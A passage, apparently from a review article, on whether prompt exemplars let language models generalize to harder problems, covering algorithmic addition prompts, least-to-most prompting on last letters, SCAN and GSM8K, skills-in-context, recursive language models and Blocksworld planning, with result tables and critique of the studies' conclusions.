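Without the formulas in the carry column, a reader would see only that the carries were 1, 0 and 0. Several wrong rules fit those carries. One is that only the units column produces a carry. Another is that a carry occurs when one digit is odd and the other even, which is true of 8 and 7 but not of 2 and 6 or of 1 and 3. The other two exemplars contradict both rules, but the model would have to notice this. With the formula, the first row shows how to calculate the carry from a sum already written out.

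Copying out the remaining digits at every step removes a second ambiguity. The model never has to find, say, the seventh digit of a long number, because the next digit to add is always the last one in the list. When Zhou, Nova and colleagues took out the carry formula or the copied lists, accuracy on long sums fell markedly.

An ordinary chain-of-thought exemplar for the same sum reads 128 + 367 = 128 + 300 + 67 = 428 + 67 = 495. Its steps are themselves additions of long numbers, so they grow with the problem, and accuracy with this prompt declined as the sums got longer. The results on the longest problems that fitted the model's input, or for parity at the longest length Anil and colleagues had reported, were:

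| Task | Longest exemplar (digits) | Test length (digits) | Algorithmic prompt | Best baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 5 | 19 | 90.5% | 9.5% |
| Subtraction | 5 | 14 | 65.6% | 16.7% |
| Multiplication | 6 | 7 | 79.7% | 5.5% |
| Parity | 8 | 20 | 95.0% | 50.0% |

Length refers to the answer, except in parity, where it refers to the string. The addition result is the most impressive, since the sums are almost four times as long as any in the prompt. The multiplication result shows that detailed steps help a lot, but it is weak evidence of extrapolation because the test problems are only one digit longer than the longest example.

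Algorithmic exemplars are far longer than plain ones, so the benefit could come from prompt length alone. Zhou, Nova and colleagues tested this by filling a prompt of equal length with more plain sums and differences, and accuracy did not improve. They also tested whether the model was following the exemplars or just using them as a cue to add in its own way. They put wrong digits into the calculations, such as 8 + 6 + 0 = 15 instead of 8 + 7 + 0 = 15. When every step contained such an error, accuracy fell to nearly zero, while errors in a minority of steps did little harm. The model was evidently using the steps in the prompt. It also relied on its training, since accuracy dropped when misleading keywords replaced the familiar ones for length and maximum.

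The experiment has no hard-exemplar condition. At nineteen digits, the model began to run out of room for its working even with three short exemplars, so three exemplars of that length could not have fitted. The 9.5 per cent shortfall may therefore have nothing to do with the exemplars being short.

### More steps and new kinds of step

The three addition exemplars show every kind of step that a 19-digit sum needs. The second exemplar, 9980 + 29, shows what to do when the second number runs out of digits, and how a carry left over at the end becomes an extra digit at the front. The third shows what to do when the first number runs out. Digit count measures how many steps a sum has, but not whether it needs a new kind of step. Without the second exemplar, for example, even 999 + 1 would need a kind of step that the prompt doesn't show, although it is shorter than 802 + 7145.

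The order of the numbers affects the procedure for subtraction, because the correct digits depend on which number is larger. Zhou, Nova and colleagues needed about twice as many steps for subtraction as for addition. They got their best results only after including every combination of positive and negative numbers in the examples, which suggests that the model could not reliably generalize to cases the examples left out.

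The model sometimes did more than repeat the steps in the exemplars. In the multiplication exemplars, a number too long to multiply directly is split once into smaller groups of digits. When a test problem required several splits, the model made them. The prompt also describes the splitting in words, and Zhou, Nova and colleagues credit that description with enabling the model to split numbers repeatedly.

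They also tried to teach the model to add many numbers by building on two-number addition. The prompt contained two examples of two-number addition and one example that added three numbers by adding two and then adding the third to the result. The model could then add more than three numbers. It did much worse without the two-number examples, even though the three-number example contains two such additions. Presumably, a single example was not enough to convey both how to add two numbers and how to repeat this for each additional number.

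A well-learned procedure can also interfere with other reasoning. Zhou, Nova and colleagues took 50 math word problems that need only addition and enlarged the numbers so that answers had up to 12 digits. One copy of the model worked out what to add and passed each sum to a second copy, which had the addition examples in its prompt. The share of correct additions rose from 61.9 to 98.4 per cent, and the share of problems solved doubled, from 27.4 to 55.8 per cent. But the share of problems the first copy set up correctly fell from 70.6 to 57.7 per cent, although the only change to its task was that it had to mark the sums for the second copy.

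### How long solutions go wrong

Zhou, Nova and colleagues looked for the operations that failed in the addition test. Their figures imply that the model got about 4 per cent of the 2,000 sums wrong. Many of these contained more than one kind of error:

| Operation | Share of failed sums with an error in it |
|---|---|
| Copying the remaining digits of the second number | 54% |
| Counting the digits of the second number | 24% |
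| Copying the answer so far | 22% |
| Writing the second number as a list | 21% |
| Copying the remaining digits of the first number | 12% |
| Calculating the new carry | 5% |
| Adding the two digits and the carry | 0% |

The model never got the single-digit arithmetic wrong. Its errors were mostly in copying, and longer numbers require more copying per step. For 128 + 367, the lists of remaining digits contain 12 digits in total over the three steps. For two 18-digit numbers they contain 342, so numbers six times as long need nearly 30 times as much copying. Listing the remaining digits avoids the need to search for a digit, but it gives the model more chances to miscopy one. The copying also explains why the first error usually occurred early in the solution, when the lists were longest. If the model had been unable to continue past the number of steps in the examples, the errors would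 have come late.

A related failure is losing one's place, which Anil and colleagues studied in models fine-tuned on parity with written steps. When the string was longer than those in training, even the first few steps were often wrong, although the models had practised those steps many times. The extra digits seemed to distract the models from the one they needed. When Anil and colleagues hid everything in the input and earlier steps that was irrelevant to the next step, the models extrapolated perfectly. The models could therefore carry out each step but had trouble finding the information it required.

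A model can also stop too soon. Models trained only on short texts tend to produce the end-of-text signal early, so Anil and colleagues padded short and long parity problems to the same total length. This helped, but the models still had trouble with longer problems, so early stopping was only part of the cause. In a prompt, the exemplars can include an explicit stopping rule that works for problems of any length. The coin exemplars number the people down to 1 and then write "DONE", and the addition exemplars stop when no digits and no carry remain.

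A solution can also be cut short because the model runs out of room. For the longer multi-number problems, Zhou, Nova and colleagues kept only the last completed step and gave it back to the model with the original prompt. This recovered a good share of the unfinished solutions. It works because each step records everything the next one needs.

Finally, errors accumulate. In every addition problem that the model answered correctly, all the intermediate steps were correct too, so one wrong step was enough to make the answer wrong. How fast errors accumulate depends on how the model learned the task. Anil and colleagues found that a LaMDA model fine-tuned on prompts with coin exemplars made errors at a roughly constant rate per step. For models fine-tuned on written steps without exemplars, the error rate jumped when the problem was longer than those in training.

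### Evidence from newer models

Current reasoning models can carry out far more steps than LaMDA or Codex could, as GPT-5 did in the addition tests by Sinha and colleagues. Those tests measure how long a model can keep applying a simple rule, so they are more relevant to copying and accumulated errors than to whether a model can infer the rule from short examples. Even GPT-5 eventually made mistakes in them, so errors still accumulate.

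Models trained on short problems also still fail on longer ones, at least when the models are small. In *Extrapolation by Association*, Cai, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers, the type of network used in current language models, to add numbers written in reverse. Those trained on numbers of up to 16 digits failed on longer ones. *The Role of Sparsity for Length Generalization in Transformers* (2025) reports that on parity with written steps, success at greater lengths depended heavily on how the network encodes each token's position. This fits the idea that models lose track of where they are in the problem.

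Cai and colleagues found that models could often exceed this limit when they were also trained on a related task, such as subtraction, with numbers of up to 32 digits. These models could then add numbers of up to about that length. Training them to copy the first of two long numbers did not have this effect, so seeing long inputs was not enough by itself. The results also varied a lot with the random starting weights.

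They then fine-tuned successive versions of SmolLM, a 360-million-weight language model, saved at different points during its original training on general text and code. That training had not taught the model reversed addition, and it scored close to zero on the task when prompted. After fine-tuning, however, later versions extrapolated better to longer sums than earlier ones. Training on general text and code apparently supplies some of what a model needs to extend a procedure. If the same is true of prompting, it would help explain why a large model can go from four coin flips to twenty with only a few short exemplars.

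## Examples that show how to break a problem down

The weak spot in a chain-of-thought exemplar for the last-letter task is the sentence that joins all the letters, which gets longer with every word on the list. Least-to-most prompting removes that sentence. Its exemplars show how to split a problem into smaller ones and how to build each answer on the one before. Zhou and colleagues took the name from educational psychology, where it means helping a student learn a skill through a graded series of prompts.

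### From one problem to a series of calls

The method uses two prompts. The decomposition prompt contains examples of problems split into subproblems, followed by the new problem, and the model answers with a list of subproblems. The solving prompt contains solved examples, then the subproblems the model has already solved, then the next subproblem. The experimenter adds each new answer to the solving prompt before asking the model to solve the next subproblem. The last subproblem is the original problem, so its answer is the final answer.

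For last letters, the subproblems are longer and longer pieces of the list. The decomposition exemplar splits "think, machine, learning" into "think", "think, machine" and "think, machine, learning". Given "river, candle, stone, garden", the model should likewise write four lists that start with "river" and grow by one word. In the solutions that Zhou and colleagues print, solving begins with the two-word list, so a four-word problem takes three more calls:

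| Call | List to solve | Earlier answer in the prompt | New letters | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | river, candle | none | r, e | re |
| 2 | river, candle, stone | re | e | ree |
| 3 | river, candle, stone, garden | ree | n | reen |

The solving exemplars use the same two lists as the chain-of-thought prompt. The difference is in the second solution, which starts from the fact that "think, machine" gives "ke" and only has to add the "g" of "learning". Together the two exemplars amount to a recursive definition, in which a function calls on its own result for a smaller input:

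$$f(w_1, w_2) = \ell(w_1)\,\ell(w_2), \qquad f(w_1, \ldots, w_n) = f(w_1, \ldots, w_{n-1})\,\ell(w_n)$$

Here $\ell(w)$ is the last letter of the word $w$, and two strings written side by side are joined. The first exemplar shows the base case (left), which needs no earlier answer. The second shows the recursive step (right), which turns an answer for $n-1$ words into an answer for $n$.

In every call after the first, the model has to add one more letter, as in the second exemplar. A twelve-word problem therefore becomes eleven small problems that each look much like an exemplar. The amount of copying still grows, because the model has to repeat the letters found so far and the prompt fills up with earlier lists and answers.

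### Last letters from four to twelve words

Zhou and colleagues tested 500 lists of common English words at each length. Their main model was code-davinci-002, a version of OpenAI's Codex. Exemplars without working solved none of the lists. The table gives the accuracy of the other two methods, along with what each method would have scored if its error rate per word had stayed at the four-word level:

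| Words | Chain of thought | At a constant error rate | Least-to-most | At a constant error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 84.2% | – | 94.0% | – |
| 6 | 69.2% | 77% | 88.4% | 91% |
| 8 | 50.2% | 71% | 83.0% | 88% |
| 10 | 39.8% | 65% | 76.4% | 86% |
| 12 | 31.8% | 60% | 74.0% | 83% |

As the lists got longer, the accuracy of both methods fell faster than a constant error rate per word would predict. Chain of thought's implied error rate rose from 4.2 per cent per word on four-word lists to 9.1 per cent on twelve-word lists, while least-to-most's rose from 1.5 to 2.5 per cent. Splitting the problem made each step more reliable and slowed the decline in accuracy, but didn't stop it.

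The advantage of least-to-most prompting didn't come from a longer prompt. Zhou and colleagues also tested a chain-of-thought prompt with eight exemplars, in which no list was an extension of another. That prompt had 573 tokens, against 123 for least-to-most with two exemplars, but the model solved only 38.4 per cent of the twelve-word lists with it. However, least-to-most uses more computation, since a twelve-word list takes a dozen calls.

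The mistakes support the idea that joining the letters was the hard step. Zhou and colleagues print five chain-of-thought failures, and in all five the model found the last letter of every word but joined the letters wrongly. For "pattern, vote, afterwards, solemn" it listed n, e, s and n, then wrote "ness", perhaps because so many English words end that way. Joining remained the main difficulty with least-to-most prompting, where 19 of 20 sampled failures on twelve-word lists contained a joining error, usually a dropped letter.

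In 7 of the 20 sampled failures on four-word lists, the model instead used the recursive step where it needed the base case. Given "upper, unexpectedly", it wrote that "upper" gives "er", as if from an earlier call, and ended up with "ery" instead of "ry". This error disappeared from the samples once the prompt had two examples of each case. One example of each had not been enough for the model to apply the cases reliably, even though a programmer would see a complete definition in the pair. Because the error can happen only once per list, it makes the decline with length look gentler than it is. With four exemplars, least-to-most scored 96.0 per cent on four words and 76.6 per cent on twelve, where a constant error rate per word predicts 88 per cent.

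The method also needed a capable model. With least-to-most prompting, the older code-davinci-001 solved 19.6 per cent of four-word lists and almost no twelve-word lists. None of the prompts included a twelve-word example, so the experiment can't show how many of the best model's remaining errors were due to the examples being short.

### SCAN and a prompt that covers the grammar

The most striking result comes from SCAN, an artificial language in which short commands stand for sequences of actions. For example, "look thrice after jump" means JUMP LOOK LOOK LOOK. Researchers use SCAN to test compositional generalization, the ability to handle new combinations of familiar parts. In its length split, the test commands require longer action sequences than the training commands.

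Zhou and colleagues wrote 14 exemplars that translate commands into actions, with the reasoning spelled out, and used them for both chain-of-thought and least-to-most prompting. Least-to-most prompting also used eight exemplars that show how to break commands down. One of these breaks "look around right thrice and walk" into "look right", "look around right", "look around right thrice" and "walk". On the length split, code-davinci-002 scored 16.7 per cent with answers only, 16.2 per cent with chain of thought and 99.7 per cent with least-to-most. Since the last two methods shared their translation exemplars, the difference between them must come from breaking the command down and solving the pieces in order.

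It is less clear how much harder the test commands were than the prompt. The longest action sequence in the translation exemplars has 8 actions, for "walk around left". A command with "around" and "thrice" on both sides of an "and" needs 48, so the difficulty gap is large when measured by number of actions. But Zhou and colleagues chose the 14 exemplars to cover the full meaning of the language, and the splitting exemplars include commands nearly as complicated as any in the test, such as "look around right thrice and walk", which stands for 25 actions. The splitting exemplars never have "twice" or "thrice" on both sides of "and" or "after", but they contain everything needed to handle such a command one side at a time.

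The notation reduced the gap further. The model wrote repetitions in a shorthand from the programming language Python, such as "LOOK" * 2, and a script expanded them afterwards, so it never had to keep count while writing out 48 actions. (In a separate test with exemplars of its own, the model could expand the shorthand with 99.7 per cent accuracy.)

Zhou and colleagues contrast their handful of exemplars with earlier specialised systems that needed more than 15,000 training examples. The comparison favours prompting, because those systems had to learn SCAN's grammar from data, while someone who already knew it chose the exemplars. But covering the grammar wasn't enough by itself, since chain-of-thought prompting covered the same meanings and failed.

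### Word problems, where every split is different

For the math word problems in GSM8K, Zhou and colleagues used a single two-step example. Elsa has 5 apples, Anna has 2 more than Elsa, and the question is how many they have together. The least-to-most version first lists two questions (how many Anna has, and how many they have together), then answers them in the same passage. The chain-of-thought version has the same arithmetic without the list of questions.

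| Steps needed | Chain of thought | Least-to-most |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 76.68% | 74.53% |
| 3 | 67.29% | 68.91% |
| 4 | 59.39% | 59.73% |
| 5 or more | 39.07% | 45.23% |
| All problems | 60.87% | 62.39% |

The gain appears on the problems furthest from the exemplar, where the method should help, but it is small. Judging from the percentages, about 325 problems needed five or more steps, and least-to-most solved 20 more of them than chain of thought did. Those 20 problems account for its entire overall lead, because the differences on shorter problems cancel out. Each score has a standard error of nearly three points, so the six-point gap is suggestive but not conclusive.

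The advantage of least-to-most prompting over chain of thought also vanished when the exemplars improved. Zhou and colleagues built better prompts for both methods from GSM8K training problems of varying complexity, and most of the test problems were no longer than these. Chain of thought then scored 68.61 per cent and least-to-most 68.01 per cent. Someone who has a few longer solved problems could apparently do as well by putting them in the prompt without any decomposition.

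Zhou and colleagues report that the model could solve almost every GSM8K problem it had failed once they gave it a correct, hand-written decomposition. They don't find this surprising, because splitting a word problem into manageable questions more or less solves it. Still, the result shows that the model could usually do the steps and had failed because it lacked the right list of them.

On DROP, a set of questions about passages of text, the split is usually obvious, and least-to-most did much better than chain of thought. On questions with numerical answers, Zhou and colleagues found that least-to-most scored 73.42 per cent to chain of thought's 59.56 for passages about American football, and 82.45 to 74.77 for other passages. One question asked how many years after her marriage to a man named Killigrew his first wife, Catherine, died. With chain of thought, the model subtracted using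 the date of Killigrew's second marriage. With least-to-most, it first asked when Catherine married and when she died, and got 17 years. In a sample of 20 least-to-most failures on DROP, 4 came from a bad split, 13 from a wrong answer to a subquestion, and 3 from errors in the answer key. The scores combine questions of all difficulties, so they are evidence that splitting helps, but they don't show whether it helps with problems harder than the exemplars.

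Decomposition prompts also transfer poorly between subjects. Zhou and colleagues report that a prompt for splitting math problems doesn't teach a model to split "Did Aristotle use a laptop?" into the questions of when Aristotle lived and when laptops appeared.

These experiments support the claim that least-to-most prompting helps a model solve problems harder than the exemplars mainly when one splitting rule works for every problem and the person writing the prompt already knows it. This is true of the last-letter task and SCAN, where the model extrapolates in length by applying the rule to problems much longer than the exemplars. In GSM8K, each problem needs its own split, the exemplar can only partly show how to find it, and most of the advantage disappears.

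### Sentences that don't split cleanly

SCAN commands are unusually easy to break down because their modifying and connecting words, such as "twice" and "after", have a fixed order of precedence, much like the operators in arithmetic. Drozdov, Schärli and colleagues (2022), in *Compositional Semantic Parsing with Large Language Models*, tried the approach on two benchmarks with more realistic English, CFQ and COGS. In both, the model translates a sentence into formal notation, which for CFQ is a database query.

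They ran into three obstacles. Splitting an English sentence requires analyzing its grammar. The knowledge needed for translation doesn't fit in one prompt, because CFQ uses more than 50 types and relations from a database and COGS uses hundreds of verbs. And the translation of a phrase can depend on the rest of the sentence. In one CFQ question, "a art director" (the benchmark's wording) becomes a statement that someone directed the art of a particular film, and in another it becomes a statement that someone is an art director by profession. A model that translates the phrase by itself has no basis for choosing between the two.

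Dynamic least-to-most prompting first uses a series of prompts to have the model parse the sentence into a tree of clauses and phrases. A matching procedure then picks examples from a pool that together cover as much of the tree as possible. Finally, the model translates a series of increasingly complex sentences that ends with the original. Each subproblem is a complete sentence, so phrases keep the context they need.

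Using Codex, the method scored 95.0 per cent on CFQ with a pool of 1,000 randomly chosen examples, about 1 per cent of the training set. The best earlier system, trained on the full set, scored 90.9 per cent. On COGS, the method scored 99.2 per cent, close to the best of the trained systems, with a pool of 89 hand-picked examples.

Decomposition mattered less on CFQ than on SCAN. On a sample of 500 CFQ questions, answer-only exemplars solved 80.8 per cent, chain of thought 87.2 and dynamic least-to-most 94.4. Drozdov and colleagues strengthened the first two methods by picking exemplars by word overlap with the question and taking a vote among 16 outputs. Even so, least-to-most's seven-point lead over chain of thought is much smaller than its 83-point lead on SCAN.

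CFQ is also not quite an easy-to-hard test. Its test set contains new combinations of familiar elements, but exemplars drawn at random from the training data can be as long and complicated as the test questions. The results therefore show that breaking questions down helps a model recombine what it has seen in realistic language, though the researchers had to write a set of parsing prompts for each benchmark.

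### Naming the skills in a single prompt

Least-to-most prompting assumes that each subproblem leads to the next, which isn't true of multiplication and many other calculations. *Skills-in-Context* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2023) instead uses one prompt and one call. The prompt contains short descriptions of basic skills, then two exemplars in which every step names the skill it uses, and then the test problem. For the last-letter task, the skills are putting the words in a numbered list and finding the last letter of a word. The exemplars add letters to a list one at a time, so they keep the recursive step of least-to-most without the separate calls.

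Their last-letter exemplars had only one or two words, and the test lists went up to 100. ChatGPT scored as follows:

| Prompt | 12 words | 50 words | 100 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 77% | 38% | 16% |
| Answers only | 85% | 46% | 28% |
| Chain of thought | 85% | 62% | 56% |
| Least-to-most | 88% | 80% | 76% |
| Skills-in-context | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A perfect score on lists 50 times as long as the longest exemplar is the largest extrapolation in any of these prompting studies, but it doesn't show that the model learned the task from two short exemplars. ChatGPT solved 77 per cent of the twelve-word lists with no exemplars, so it evidently could already do the task but needed help to do it reliably. Chen and colleagues argue that the hard versions of their tasks were new to the models because zero-shot scores on them were mostly below 50 per cent, but their own results for ChatGPT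 on twelve-word lists don't support this.

For the older text-davinci-003, the comparison between the three kinds of exemplar is more trustworthy than the comparison with zero-shot. On lists of twelve words, the model scored 31 per cent with chain of thought, 80 with least-to-most and 98 with skills-in-context. Its zero-shot score was zero at every length up to twelve words, even on lists of a single word, where the answer is one letter. A model that can write the last letters of twelve words after two exemplars can surely find the last letter of one word, so without exemplars it probably misunderstood the instruction or gave its answers in the wrong form.

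Chen and colleagues tested which parts of the prompt improved accuracy, using a puzzle in which the solver picks numbers from a row to get the highest total without picking two neighbours. The exemplars had four or five numbers and the test rows had eight. The full prompt scored 98 per cent. Without the opening descriptions of the skills it scored 94, and without the skill names in the steps it scored 82. Plain chain of thought scored 72. Naming the skill used in each step therefore mattered more than describing the skills in advance.

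Chen and colleagues also tried a skills-in-context prompt written for GSM8K on the much harder competition problems in MATH. ChatGPT solved 31.3 per cent of them, compared with 28.2 per cent with a chain-of-thought prompt for GSM8K, so skills-in-context prompts do carry over to harder problems to some extent. With a skills-in-context prompt written for MATH, it solved 40.6 per cent. They also examined failures in four kinds of task, including GSM8K and MATH, and found that the most common cause was a basic skill missing from the prompt, especially one the model didn't already have.

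### Models that hand subproblems to other calls

In Zhou and colleagues' method, a person decides what the subproblems should look like, but more recent systems leave that to the model. *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) stores a long input as a variable in a programming environment instead of putting it in the model's prompt. The model writes code that reads parts of the input, splits it, and sends the pieces to further model calls. A loop of a few lines can launch thousands of these calls, and their answers are returned as values that the code can combine.

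This system's prompt gave GPT-5 general instructions for using the environment rather than easy exemplars, and GPT-5 had to work out how to split each task. Zhang and colleagues tested the system on OOLONG, where a question depends on nearly every entry in a long text, and on OOLONG-Pairs, where it depends on nearly every pair of entries.

| System | OOLONG | OOLONG-Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 alone | 44.0 | 0.1 |
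| With the code environment, no further calls | 36.0 | 43.9 |
| With calls to a smaller model | 56.0 | 58.0 |
| With up to three levels of calls | 58.0 | 76.0 |

Much of the gain on OOLONG-Pairs came from the model being able to write code. Delegation raised scores further on both tasks, though the tests had only 50 and 20 questions. But when Zhang and colleagues ran the system on Qwen3-Coder, an open model, allowing further calls lowered its score on questions about code from 66 to 56 per cent. *Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026), which repeated the core experiments with the open models DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2, warns of redundant calls that slow the system down and greatly increase the amount of text it processes.

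*Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) trains a model to open a separate context for each subproblem, solve it there and return only the answer to the context that called it. In least-to-most prompting, by contrast, every call contains all the earlier subproblems and their solutions, so the prompt grows with each subproblem. In long solutions, models often make copying errors or lose their place, and keeping each context small should make both less common.

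Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026), in *Language model harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*, tested whether training of this kind extends to longer problems. A harness is the software around a model that determines what each call to the model contains. They trained a Qwen3 model with reinforcement learning on short tasks, with and without a recursive harness, and tested it on versions 2 to 64 times as long. With the harness, performance on the long tasks rose roughly in step with performance on the short ones. Without it, the model improved much less on the long tasks than on the short ones. They attribute this to the harness splitting a longer task into calls the model can still handle, and cite least-to-most prompting as an early example of the same effect.

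Such training didn't always produce the split, so they also fine-tuned a more capable model, Qwen3.8-27B, on about 8,000 worked solutions to synthetic tasks. To create the tasks, they gave Claude Opus 5.5 separate examples from each type of benchmark and asked it to find a program that would solve them. The resulting model, RLM-27B, improved on its predecessor by 12.4 points on average. As with the SCAN prompt, though, part of the improvement came from decompositions worked out beforehand, in this case by a stronger model.

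A final experiment compared prompting with training. Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab linked tasks in chains of four, where solving one task unlocks the next. RLM-27B solved single tasks 97.5 per cent of the time, so at a constant error rate it should complete about 90 per cent of the chains, but it completed only 55.2 per cent. Adding a hint to the prompt to solve one task and pass the rest to a fresh call lowered its completion rate to 47.2 per cent, while fine-tuning it on examples of that strategy raised the rate to 77.5 per cent. The same fine-tuning lowered the original Qwen3.8-27B's rate from 19.3 to 9.9 per cent. Learning to pass tasks on didn't help that model because it solved single tasks only 57.7 per cent of the time.

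## Planning problems with more objects than the examples

When adding numbers or doing the last-letter task, the solver always knows which digit or word comes next. In a planning problem, the solver has to choose each action, and a bad choice can block later ones. A standard test is Blocksworld, a puzzle with labelled blocks on a table and a hand that holds one block at a time. The hand can pick up a block from the table, put one down there, stack one on another block or unstack it. It can't lift a block or place anything on it while another block is on top.

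Suppose B is on A, C is on the table, and the goal is to have A on B and C on A. The plan has six actions: unstack B, put it down, pick up A, stack it on B, pick up C, and stack it on A. A solver that moved C onto A as soon as B was out of the way could not then lift A.

Planning suits easy-to-hard experiments because a program can generate problems with any number of blocks and another program can check the answers. The checker, usually VAL, simulates the plan and accepts it if every action is legal and the blocks end up where the goal requires. It works on problems written in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), which describes the objects, legal actions, starting state and goal.

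Large problems are much harder to solve by trial and error. *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) describes a Blocksworld layout in which the number of possible states grows factorially with the number of blocks, while the length of the shortest solution grows only about linearly. But every Blocksworld problem can be solved simply by putting all the blocks on the table and then building the goal towers from the bottom up. A model that has this method needs more steps for larger problems, but no new kinds of steps.

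### Stacks of up to twenty blocks

In *Chain of Thoughtlessness?*, Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati tested whether examples could teach such a method. They focused on what they call table-to-stack problems, where every block starts on the table and the goal is a single stack. The solver must find the bottom block and add the others in the order given by the goal. A stack of three blocks takes four actions, and a stack of 20 takes 38.

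The prompts ranged from general to very specific. The most general only added "let's think step by step". Another, the progression proof, listed the state of the blocks before and after each action and explained why the action was legal, a format that would work for any PDDL problem. A third demonstrated the general Blocksworld method on problems with three and four blocks. The stacking prompt demonstrated only the building half of that method, with stacks of two and three blocks. An even narrower version covered only stacks in alphabetical order.

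Stechly and colleagues distinguish the problems a prompt should help with from the problems it does help with. Someone who writes out how to build a stack of three blocks expects the model to handle taller stacks and other block orders, since the procedure is the same. They don't expect it to know how to take a stack apart, which the example never shows. If the model improves only on stacks of about the size shown, the prompt helps with far fewer problems than its writer intended.

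The table gives accuracy on 261 table-to-stack problems with 3 to 20 blocks:

| Prompt | GPT-4 | GPT-4-Turbo | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 3.8% | 19.1% | 10.0% |
| Zero-shot, "let's think step by step" | 5.0% | 21.0% | 10.3% |
| Plans for various Blocksworld problems, without reasoning | 6.1% | 13.7% | 16.4% |
| Progression proof | 6.9% | 15.3% | 4.6% |
| General Blocksworld method | 51.3% | 37.1% | 37.1% |
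| Plans for table-to-stack problems, without reasoning | 8.8% | 18.0% | 15.7% |
| Stacking prompt | 59.3% | 40.6% | 24.5% |

The main result is GPT-4's rise from 3.8 to 59.3 per cent with the stacking prompt. Stechly and colleagues say that only the most specific prompt comes close to this improvement, and conclude that the model is matching patterns rather than learning a procedure. Their own table doesn't fit this conclusion well, because the general method got GPT-4 to 51.3 per cent, and the eight-point difference from the stacking prompt is just under two standard errors. Claude 3 Opus did clearly better with the general method than with the stacking prompt.

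The two successful prompts both include a rule for choosing the next action. The progression proof shows how to check that an action is legal but not how to choose one, and it helped GPT-4 very little. Plans without reasoning didn't help much either. Examples with a usable rule improved accuracy even when half of that rule, the part about taking towers apart, was irrelevant to the test.

Another part of the study, which tested each prompt on the whole class of problems it was meant for, supports their conclusion better. They report that accuracy improved meaningfully only for the narrowest classes and that the gains faded when problems had more than a handful of blocks. Accuracy on table-to-stack problems also fell as the stacks grew, whichever prompt they used. A conventional planning program solved every problem.

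The average scores don't show whether the fall was steeper than accumulating errors would produce. If the 261 problems were spread evenly over the 18 heights, a model that misplaced one block in twenty at every height would solve about 60 per cent of them, which is almost exactly GPT-4's score with the stacking prompt. An even spread would also mean that GPT-4 solved many stacks far taller than three blocks, since three-block stacks would make up only about 6 per cent of the test.

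Taking a vote among several answers did not help, though it often does on questions with short answers. Stechly and colleagues sampled five plans for each problem, but for most problems all five were different, so they had to pick one at random.

### Coin flips, last letters and arithmetic at greater lengths

Stechly and colleagues also extended the original coin-flip and last-letter tests and added an arithmetic task in which GPT-4-Turbo had to simplify nested expressions such as 3 / (9 − (5 + 1)), where every intermediate result is a single digit.

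| Prompt | Coin flips, 1 to 28 people | Last letters, 1 to 20 words | Arithmetic, 1 to 29 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 56.4% | 10.0% | 24.1% |
| Zero-shot, "let's think step by step" | 95.7% | 52.5% | 56.1% |
| Exemplars with reasoning | 98.9% | 51.1% | 50.4% |

Extrapolation worked well on coin flips, where accuracy with the original chain-of-thought prompt was perfect for up to four people and first fell below 90 per cent at 31. On the other two tasks, accuracy dropped quickly as problems got longer, and exemplars did no better than the instruction to think step by step. On last letters, exemplars scored about 40 points higher than a bare question, but the instruction alone gained at least as much. Exemplars helped on arithmetic once the prompt stated that all intermediate answers were single digits. The score was then 69.3 per cent with exemplars and 42.8 per cent with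 the instruction alone.

Stechly and colleagues argue that accumulated errors can't explain the arithmetic failures, because all five models they checked correctly answered all 118 sums, differences, products and quotients of two single digits that give another single digit. They infer that the models failed to learn the procedure from the exemplars. This doesn't follow, because the solver also has to find the innermost bracket and copy a long expression at each step, and copying was the main source of errors in long additions. Errors in carrying out the procedure could also explain the last-letter answers. With exemplars, GPT-4-Turbo tended to find the right letters but put them in the wrong order or repeated them the wrong number of times.

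### Easy exemplars against hard ones

Unlike the Blocksworld tests with stacks of up to twenty blocks, *Exploring and Benchmarking Planning Capabilities of Large Language Models* (Bohnet, Nova and colleagues, 2024) compared small exemplars with large ones. The researchers gave Google's Gemini models exemplars with either 3 to 7 blocks or 8 to 9 blocks, and tested both prompts on problems with 8 to 9 blocks. Each exemplar was a problem and a plan, without reasoning.

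| Model and number of exemplars | Accuracy with 3–7-block exemplars | Accuracy with 8–9-block exemplars |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, 1 | 13.7% | 12.3% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, 70 | 23.3% | 11.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, 1 | 25.6% | 20.3% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, 70 | 36.3% | 18.4% |

Accuracy was higher with easier exemplars in all four comparisons. The percentages imply about 300 test problems, so the differences with one exemplar could be due to chance, but those with 70 are far too large to be. Going from one exemplar to 70 raised Gemini 1.5 Pro's accuracy by more than ten points when the exemplars were easy and not at all when they were hard. This may be because, when a plan comes without reasoning, the model must work out why each action was chosen, which is harder for a long plan. Seventy long plans also make a much longer prompt than seventy short ones.

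The result is weaker in Logistics, a planning task about delivering packages by truck and aeroplane. Given 30 easy exemplars, with one or two packages each, Gemini 1.5 Pro solved 11.3 per cent of problems with three to five packages. Given 30 hard exemplars, the same size as the test problems, it solved 8.0 per cent, a difference within the margin of error. Easy exemplars aren't always better, since on the easy problems the model solved 57.6 per cent with a single hard exemplar and 35.3 per cent with a single easy one.

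Fine-tuning reversed the Blocksworld result. Bohnet, Nova and colleagues trained a smaller model, Gemini 1.0 S, on optimal plans. On problems with 8 to 9 blocks, it solved 81.6 per cent after training on 3 to 7 blocks and 92.6 per cent after training on 8 to 9. The gap was wider on problems with 8 to 20 blocks, where the model solved 34.2 per cent after training on 3 to 7 blocks and 67.0 per cent after training on 8 to 20. Hard plans evidently contain useful information that the Gemini 1.5 models couldn't extract from a prompt.

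Newer training methods also use failed attempts. In *Search, Fail, Recover*, Beresnev, Makharev and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on Blocksworld problems that need up to 16 actions. The training data included examples of abandoning a bad plan and returning to an earlier point. On problems that need up to 42 actions, the model's success rate was 13 percentage points higher than that of a model trained only on correct plans, although the test also included short problems. Examples in a prompt usually show only the correct plan, so they don't show how to recover from a mistake.

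### Trips with two more cities

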